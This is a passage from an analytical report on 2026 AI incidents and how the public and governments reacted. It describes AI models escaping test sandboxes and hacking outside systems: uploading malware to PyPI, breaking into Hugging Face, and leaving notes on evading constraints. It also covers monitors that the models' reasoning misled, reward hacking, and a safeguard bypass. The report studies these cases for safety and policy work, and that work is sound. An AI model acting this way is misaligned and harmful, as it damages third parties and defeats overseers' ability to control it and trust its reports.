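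Early press reports also show how much word choice affects the way readers judge an incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the connection open and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Readers can easily take an escape for a near disaster, while a misunderstanding sounds like something a checklist would fix.

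Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, already blamed both operations and the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions were reckless. It also said it should not have relied in July on what Claude said it believed.

Most of the new evidence came from experiments on the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of Python code, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

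Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, correcting the belief should have changed the behavior.

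The July account was partly right, though, because the models' beliefs did affect their behavior, at least when the evidence was clear enough. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the software. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had known its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorized this.

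The two accounts partly explain different things. An open connection explains how Claude reached strangers' computers, and Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but it doesn't explain what Claude did once there. Claude also took unauthorized actions in the British government's test, where the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, which helps separate the two causes. A developer that accepted only the July account might misdirect its response by sealing its sandboxes and leaving the model's behavior alone.

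The September account has weaknesses too. Anthropic was investigating itself, AI graders classified much of the output, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The evidence about the models' internal states was weak. Anthropic had also learned that one break-in did more damage than it first reported, but it revised its assessment mainly because of how the models behaved in the replays, so the change was not simply outcome bias.

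One decision in Mythos 5's training faintly resembles the shuttle program, where the argument for flying with damaged rings was that the damage was within the range seen before. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of them with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, including tasks in which it had to accept failure. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The comparison is limited because this was a single decision, while the culture Vaughan described developed over years.

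### Was Hugging Face a one-off?

An even more reassuring way to see OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was as a freak event. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) says that people understandably saw it as singular at first, but that after Anthropic's disclosure it "no longer looks singular". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more careful, saying that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Later news that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal in June made it harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was a one-off.

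The theory is more plausible if it refers only to the exact chain of events. The agents needed an unknown software flaw to get out, and that combination may never recur. Other models might still be willing to do something similar, and Anthropic tested this with a simplified copy of the attack. It made the hacking steps easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%). Anthropic says it had deliberately trained that version on 80 environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating.

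The behavior isn't inevitable in a capable model, which is good news. But it seems to depend on training flaws that another developer could easily reproduce, and that Anthropic admits it has not fully eliminated from its own training.

### Telling a safeguard from luck

One harmless outcome is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose that a reliable safeguard stops 99% of attacks, and that half of all attacks would fail without it. A single attack is then only about twice as likely to end harmlessly with the safeguard as without it, while ten in a row are more than 900 times as likely to. Waiting for nine more real attacks would be too dangerous, so developers have to rerun the first one, varying the situation so that they don't test the same lucky circumstances ten times.

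Anthropic claims that its production safeguards, which were switched off at the time, would have blocked the break-ins. That prediction was reasonable, and later tests partly confirmed it, but the incidents themselves are not examples of the safeguards holding. The table lists what limited the harm in the three incidents and what might have limited it.

| Safeguard | Running at the time? | What Anthropic found |
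|---|---|---|
| PyPI's removal of malicious software | Yes | Worked within an hour, after 15 systems had run the software |
| The internal research model's decision to stop | Yes | The model kept attacking in most reruns |
| Filters that block hacking | No | Would have blocked all three attacks |
| Automatic checks on an agent's actions | No | Would have denied 66%, 55% and 7% of actions in the three incidents |
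| A monitor that reviews logs afterwards | No | Flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |

PyPI's removal of the package was a real safeguard, but Anthropic didn't control it, and it came too late for one victim. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. That limited the damage, but neither Anthropic nor Claude had arranged it. The model's decision to stop, which may have been luck, was one of the main reasons for optimism in July.

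A harmless ending can also hide a partial failure. As van Steen et al. (2026) point out about cyberattacks, some defenses may have given way before another one held, or an alert employee may have noticed the attack just in time. Someone reviewing a near miss should therefore ask:

- What stopped the harm, and had anyone put it there for that purpose?
- Which safeguards had already failed, and how many were left?
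- Could the cause of those failures also defeat the ones that remain? Mythos 5's reasoning misled the model and then the monitor.
- If the same event happened ten more times with small changes, how often would it end badly?
- How often do similar situations arise, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong?
- Does the explanation rest on what the people or models involved said about themselves, and has anyone tested it?
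- Is the comparison with the original standard, or only with the last time things turned out fine?
- Would we think the same of these decisions if someone had been hurt?

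## How an incident becomes a public alarm

People judge most risks with little evidence of their own. Few residents of a town test its water, and few users of AI agents read the logs. Most rely on what other people say, and those people are often relying on hearsay too. One event can therefore lead to widespread demand for action even though hardly anyone has learned anything new about the danger.

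### Two reasons to repeat what others say

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which talk about a risk makes examples easier to recall, which makes the risk seem more likely and leads people to talk about it more. They argue that people take part both because they learn from what others seem to believe and because they want to avoid disapproval.

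Learning from others, though usually sensible, can mislead a whole town. Suppose each resident has a piece of evidence about a waste dump that is right 70% of the time, and all start out undecided. The first two to speak happen to have alarming evidence and call the dump dangerous. The third has reassuring evidence, but two alarming observations outweigh one reassuring one, so the third should still put the chance of danger at 70% and agree with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may end up agreeing on the basis of two observations.

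If the dump is harmless, there is a 9% chance that the first two speakers will both be wrong and start a false alarm. If it is dangerous, there is the same chance that the town will start out believing it is safe. If all thousand residents had reported their own evidence instead of their conclusions, about 700 would have been right, and the town would have known the answer.

Fear of disapproval makes this worse. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants in an experiment which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but when everyone else in the room, following Asch's instructions, gave the same wrong answer, participants went along about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when even one other person answered correctly. When people hide their doubts about the dump for fear of seeming callous, the next listener takes them for believers.

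Millions of people may independently see the same danger in the same event, so a strong public reaction isn't necessarily a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein think a cascade did follow the crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996. Officials apparently doubted that terrorists were responsible, but they publicly took the idea seriously because denying it would have seemed reckless. The government soon tightened airport security. Investigators concluded in 2000 that a fuel tank had exploded.

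Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start or steer cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These may be activists, officials, journalists or companies, and they may be sincere. Companies that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicize cases in which juries awarded enormous damages. Such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, and Kuran and Sunstein count the American civil rights struggle among their examples of cascades.

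Kuran and Sunstein's clearest example of a planned campaign is the one against Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set out to repeat its warning in so many outlets that shoppers couldn't miss it. The group estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figure at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. By then apple growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million. Kuran and Sunstein consider the scare unjustified, though they note that two scientists later defended the evidence behind it.

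### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report black sludge, sickening smells and burned children.

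Officials ordered tests, which found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The EPA said these levels were not threatening, but this seems to have reassured few residents. In June 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and started going door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and urged her neighbors to report every possible symptom, even a couple of extra pimples.

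That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. Other residents wanted to know why a place too dangerous for a one-year-old was safe for everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to relocate 239 families.

The alarm kept growing even as scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say that the dangers had been exaggerated. In early 1979, Congress heard reports of very high rates of miscarriage and disease in the area. The data were later discredited, but at the time anyone who questioned them risked being accused of a cover-up. Another study, also later discredited, reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA had finished reviewing it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A scientific panel Carey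 had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its conclusions had no visible effect. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed a law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

Both of Kuran and Sunstein's motives appear here. Residents took their fears from one another and from the press, while people with doubts had good reason to keep quiet. The government's actions also served as evidence of danger. A family that sees the state move its neighbors out has some reason to think its own house is dangerous, even if the governor is acting mainly to win an election.

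Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk. They cite a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of contamination, and follow-up studies that found no abnormal trends in residents' health. Their conclusion is probably too reassuring. Their source for the follow-up studies is a booklet by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that accepted money from industry. A longer follow-up by New York's health department, completed after their article, found no overall excess of cancer among former residents but did find signs, based on small numbers, of more birth defects and premature births than expected. The alarm of 1978 to 1980 went well beyond the evidence of the time, but there may have been a real hazard behind it.

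### Why some serious risks attract little notice

The same theory can explain neglect, since people also stay calm when others do. Roger Kasperson and colleagues made neglect more central in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compared news of a danger to a signal passing through relay stations, such as scientists, government agencies, reporters, activists and friends. Each station selects part of the signal, interprets it, and strengthens or weakens it before passing it on. People's responses then have further effects, such as falling house prices, lawsuits or distrust of a whole industry, which can spread far beyond the original event.

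A signal tends to fade when the harm is familiar, undramatic and not obviously anyone's fault. Kuran and Sunstein point out that collisions with deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996, but few people think of deer as dangerous. While Love Canal was in the news, the government did little about smoking beyond issuing health warnings, though by the 1990s tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year.

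AI failures vary in the same way. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in May 2026 that an internal model had got around its sandbox to post test results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, when it should have posted them in a private channel. This incident seems to have attracted far less attention than the July break-in, which had an outside victim and resembled a familiar crime. Both were failures of containment, and someone who had taken the first seriously would have found the second less surprising.

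The framework describes reactions after the fact better than it predicts them, because it lists many influences without a way to tell which will prevail. The word "amplification" also implies that the signal has a correct strength, which is often what people are arguing about.

### Errors of fact and differences of value

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to treating public fears mainly as mistakes. They were reviewing a book in which Sunstein proposed giving more authority over risk to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis. Kahan and colleagues argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of how society should work, a tendency they call cultural cognition. For instance, after reading about an AI break-in, someone who distrusts big companies may see a serious danger, while someone who admires inventors may see a minor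 problem to be expected in a new technology.

Kahan and colleagues argue that people who fear a technology are often expressing a judgment about the kind of society it belongs to. They say this explains better than common mental errors do why individuals differ about risk, why experts also disagree, and why the disputes become so bitter. If they are right, leaving decisions about risk to experts removes people's values from the law along with their mistakes.

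Sunstein replied that cultural cognition, when it produces factual beliefs, is largely one more ordinary limit on human reasoning. He argued that officials should respect people's values but can ignore their factual errors without being undemocratic. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews influence experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular perceptions as failures of reasoning. Ten years later, the Cultural Cognition Project's retrospective *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* called Sunstein's position the orthodox view in decision science.

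Sunstein is right about the probability of harm, because whether a dump causes cancer doesn't depend on what people think of chemical companies. Values properly affect how bad a harm seems and how much it is worth paying to prevent it. But Kahan and Slovic's point about experts is a serious problem for AI. Experts' estimates of the largest dangers differ enormously and there is no long record to check them against, so an official who wants a neutral estimate may not be able to find one.

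### A warning shot or a patched bug

In debates about AI, a warning shot is a limited event that people take to show that a much larger danger is real. Many people saw the Hugging Face break-in as one. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes Justin Bullock calling it one of the first real cases of the loss of control that safety researchers had long feared. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the testing was normal but people would come to see the incident as a turning point, because models were now powerful enough that a failed test could harm outsiders.

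Others thought the event less alarming than it sounded. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Nolan interviewed, said the models had pursued their assigned goal, a good score on the test, in an unexpected way, and that there was no sign they were secretly pursuing another. In August, OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because stealing an answer raises the score but defeats the purpose of the test.

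The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that such disagreements are unavoidable, because people infer that an incident is a warning shot rather than observe it directly. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the chatbot, people shared jokes about it, and similar behavior in later models no longer seemed new.

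Branwen thinks early warnings will usually be easy to dismiss. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can call it a minor bug. A weak system's attempts at deception will also look clumsy, much as a small child's threats do. People who promise to worry once they see a warning shot have therefore committed to nothing, since they can still dismiss any incident that doesn't convince them.

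He is right about people who never say what would change their minds, but the circularity is avoidable. Suppose two people each put the chance of a serious danger from AI at 10%, and both think a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be 80% likely if the danger were real. The first thinks it would be 60% likely even without the danger, since software always has bugs, while the second thinks it would be only 8% likely. After the break-in, the first should raise the 10% to about 13% and the second to about 53%. They agree on every fact about the event, but it is a warning shot only for the second. Writing down their numbers in advance would show them exactly what they disagreed about and make it hard for either to change the standard later.

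### Should safety advocates plan for warning shots?

Early arguments about advanced AI often assumed that a catastrophe would come with little warning, which left no earlier incidents to prepare for. Some safety advocates now think partial failures are more likely. Companies replace their models often, and a model may be very good at some things and bad at others, so it might attempt something dangerous and fail. These advocates want to agree beforehand on what different events would mean, make public predictions and have proposals ready, because people reason badly in a crisis.

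Others think that relying on such events is a mistake, and some find it callous to hope for one. People may not see right away that AI caused a disaster. If an AI system killed patients in many hospitals, each hospital might at first blame a power cut or a faulty update, and much of the public might have lost interest by the time investigators found the common cause. An event will build support for restraint only if it comes early enough to matter, surprises people, is clearly due to AI and makes people want less AI. An AI-assisted pandemic might not meet the last two conditions, since its origin could be hard to trace and governments would probably want AI's help in fighting it. A wave of AI cyberattacks could also increase demand for AI defenses.

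A third view is that accidents are useful mainly to engineers. People already agree that planes should be safe, but investigators learn details from a crash that no theory would have given them. They can learn these without public alarm, but only if someone preserves the evidence.

People who think a catastrophe is likely and time is short have a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to present ambiguous evidence as strong. If they have already prepared a proposal and are waiting for an event to justify it, they may decide too quickly that such an event has happened.

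### The dispute over evidence of scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

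Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that much of the evidence for scheming had similar faults. It relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses, proper comparisons, and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. It also used words such as "pretending" that assumed too much about the models. They thought researchers already worried about AI might over-interpret what they saw.

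According to a widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Fewer retellings mentioned that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing, because the model couldn't. In another case, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that the models could hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that the result might show only that models follow instructions.

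They also proposed a way to test whether a menacing story explained a result. Some experiments gave a model a task, then told it to shut down, and treated any hesitation as resistance to human control. A researcher could instead give the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the original result would be weak evidence of a wish to survive. They accepted some of the findings they reviewed, including that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also did not claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models.

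A researcher involved in several of the criticized experiments welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper comparisons, but argued that experiments have different purposes. If developers say that a model never blackmails anyone, a single contrived case refutes them, though it can't show how common blackmail is. The researcher also denied that the team behind a well-known blackmail experiment had hidden its artificial setup, and defended words like "believe" and "want" on the grounds that if a model plays a character, the character's apparent goals matter because users deal mostly with that character. The defense of single cases is sound as long as everyone who repeats the result keeps to the narrow claim, but journalists and advocates often don't.

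In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence outside the laboratory by collecting 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. They found no catastrophic cases, but in some incidents models lied to users or got around safeguards and did real harm.

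These cases show that the behavior also occurs outside contrived tests. They can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because people choose which transcripts to post. Not all 698 cases involve scheming, since the category includes models that openly disobeyed. The comparison with posts suggests that growing interest alone doesn't explain the increase, but more people may also be using AI agents, and users may have become more willing to post a screenshot when something goes wrong. An availability cascade would also increase the number of these screenshots.

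### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

Alarming incidents bring attention and support to advocates of stricter rules, and an audience to news organizations. AI companies' interests are more mixed, and the reaction to OpenAI's disclosure in July shows why.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says that a story about a model "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model and makes the product sound powerful. Heather Ceylan, a security executive at the software company Box, thought the announcement made both companies look good and presented OpenAI as the responsible adult that had contained a frightening technology. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thought the real story was reckless testing and poor monitoring. Lawfare similarly called OpenAI's way of telling the story the most revealing thing about the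 incident.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* took the opposite side. It cited a Reuters report that one of OpenAI's agents had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the break-in.

A company that sells AI agents to banks or hospitals, or that hopes to avoid regulation or a lawsuit, has an interest in keeping people calm. The same company may want investors to think its models are powerful and customers to think they are reliable. It can do both by saying that an incident shows extraordinary ability but happened only because the usual safeguards were off. Klingebiel thinks such talk can backfire, and blames much of the public hostility to AI on the industry's own claims that AI is dangerous and will destroy jobs.

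Someone's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Anyone who argues that the July disclosure was mainly a publicity stunt has to explain the order of events. Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the attack to the authorities, so OpenAI could choose how to tell the story but probably could not have kept it quiet.

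## How governments and AI companies respond after an incident

Public alarm usually fades before legislators can write a good law. Political scientists have studied what officials do in the months after a shock, and four of their theories help in judging the American responses to the AI events of 2026.

### Four theories of what happens after a shock

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle." Experts may know about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public. People then demand that the government solve it, and believe that it can. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and another problem soon replaces this one in the news. Downs also observed that the agencies and programs governments create during the enthusiasm often outlive it. If he is right, responding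 quickly matters less than creating lasting jobs for people to work on the problem.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when few people suffer from a problem, many benefit from its cause, and the subject is too dull to hold attention for long. Few people have suffered from an AI break-in, and many benefit from AI. But AI companies produce new stories every month, so interest may last longer than Downs would have predicted.

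In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a rule can pass when officials recognize a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favorable. He called the period when all three coincide a policy window. Because these windows close quickly, advocates tend to attach proposals they have already written to the latest problem. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that a rule passed in a hurry may suit an older problem better than the event that got it passed.

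Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the events that open opportunities for policy change, which he called focusing events. They are sudden, rare and harmful (or show that harm is possible), and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events affected policy more where an organized group of specialists was ready to use them, as seismologists and engineers were after earthquakes. AI incidents fit his definition imperfectly because a company often finds them in its own logs and can choose when to tell everyone else, so the focusing event is usually the disclosure.

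Moshe Maor's *Policy Overreaction* (2012) defines an over-reaction as a policy whose costs exceed its benefits. This is close to the cost-benefit test, except that Maor counts perceived costs and benefits as well as real ones. He later described under-reaction as a slow or insufficient response to a growing risk, or no response at all. He has also argued that politicians sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately, for example to calm the public or to look decisive. When they do, the strictness of the response will depend on its political rewards as well as on the evidence.

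### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. The plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny. It found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had at first made the same mistake. Nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, set standards and share such lessons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training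 and emergency planning. These changes fit the cause of the accident well. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but they signed no treaty. The accident had done no harm abroad, and American regulators could fix most of what it had revealed.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation on April 28. Five months after the explosion, countries adopted two treaties, one requiring governments to notify others of a nuclear accident and one on emergency assistance.

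They could move so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The Soviet Union and its rivals were all members, and the agency employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers. It had also published guidelines on notification and assistance in 1984 and 1985, which gave negotiators a starting point. They had no such starting point for a treaty on reactor safety, which was closer to the cause of the disaster, and countries did not adopt one until 1994.

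Severity mattered too, since an accident that harmed nobody abroad was unlikely to produce a treaty. But the 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and led only to a voluntary action plan. By then the notification treaty was in force, most of the harm was in Japan, and no proposal for a new treaty had broad support. Three accidents are too few to prove a general rule, but they fit Kingdon's and Birkland's view that the result depends heavily on what people had prepared beforehand.

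### The June export controls

The responses to the AI events of 2026 were much faster.

| Trigger | Response | Delay | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reports a way around Fable 5's safeguards (June 11) | Export controls | One day | Lifted on June 30 |
| OpenAI identifies its models as the Hugging Face intruder (July 21) | Two House bills | Two days | Not law by December |
| OpenAI and Anthropic learn of their break-ins (July) | Pauses in some training and testing | Days to weeks | Most of Anthropic's paused work had resumed by August 31; OpenAI's largest run was on hold on August 18 |
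| Anthropic tells officials about false visa applications (October 9) | Reporting mandate | Same day | Further demands on companies by December |

The strictest response came first, and it was not triggered by an incident as this report defines one. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. At 1 p.m. on June 12, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including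 Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that did not even require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

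Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask.

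If other models offer the same help, withdrawing Fable removes almost none of the danger that Amazon demonstrated, so r in the cost-benefit test is close to zero. Officials may have feared a bigger danger, that someone would soon find a way to unlock all of the model's hacking skills, but a minor bypass is only weak evidence of that. If a minor bypass would turn up within three days 90% of the time with poor safeguards and 60% of the time with sound ones, an official who had put the chance of poor safeguards at 10% should raise it to about 14%. Anthropic had warned at the launch that some bypasses were inevitable.

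Controls based on nationality were also poorly suited to stopping a bypass that an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. They make more sense as a response to suspected foreign access. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for that suspicion may have been stronger than Amazon's report, but outsiders can't easily judge because the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

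A source who knew the government's thinking blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that it had dismissed the bypass as an isolated case and that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The government lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The filter closely targets the problem in the report but probably does much less to address the broader worry about Mythos.

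The order had a longer effect on how companies release models. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that OpenAI had to preview its GPT-5.6 models for the government before their wider release in July. One person called this a "de-facto licensing regime". The arrangement resembles the lasting programs that Downs described, except that Congress had not authorized it and nobody had published its standards. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

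### The Kill Switch Act

On July 21, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Lieu said powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and that the government needs clear authority to stop them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

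The bill's draft is dated July 13, the day Hugging Face shut the intruders out. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face did not announce the break-in until three days later, and that OpenAI took another five days to name its own models as the intruder. So although the bill looks like a response to the break-in, its drafters could hardly have had the incident in mind. Kingdon's theory would predict this, and there is nothing improper about it. A bill written calmly before the news broke might even be better than one written in a panic, but it's still worth checking whether it would have helped.

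The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Covered incidents are:

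- sabotage of an instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

All of these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability, so the company would probably have had no duty to report the break-in.

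A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is arguably no longer controlled once the models have escaped from it. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", which it leaves undefined. Without the exclusion, the break-in might well have counted as a loss of control.

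The exclusion also limits the emergency power. The Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, so the power would probably have been unavailable in July. The power would not have covered Amazon's bypass in June either.

Even a broader power would have done little for Hugging Face, because no one can order the shutdown of an attacker they haven't identified. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it halted many of its research runs without being ordered to. A kill switch would not have fixed the company's failure to notice the problem and pass on warnings.

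The bill's supporters have a stronger argument about future systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. A company that never has to check may find out too late that it can't. The exclusion for testing has a purpose, since testers provoke bad behavior deliberately and having to report every instance might discourage them from looking. But the exclusion shouldn't cover a test that reaches a third party's computers.

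The bill is also more careful than the June order. The government's action would have to be proportionate to the incident, and milder options would include slowing a system down or disabling a single capability. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress. The company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime, and ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

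In August, Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Most of the hacks he cited were of a kind that the bill's definition excludes.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic could act without a vote, and they knew much more than Congress did about what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was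 still on hold in mid-August.

Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of an important security boundary immediately alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new system would alert everyone who needs to act, which fits the cause well, since the warning signs in May never reached the people running the server. However, it still depends on employees following the instruction to pause, even when a deadline is close.

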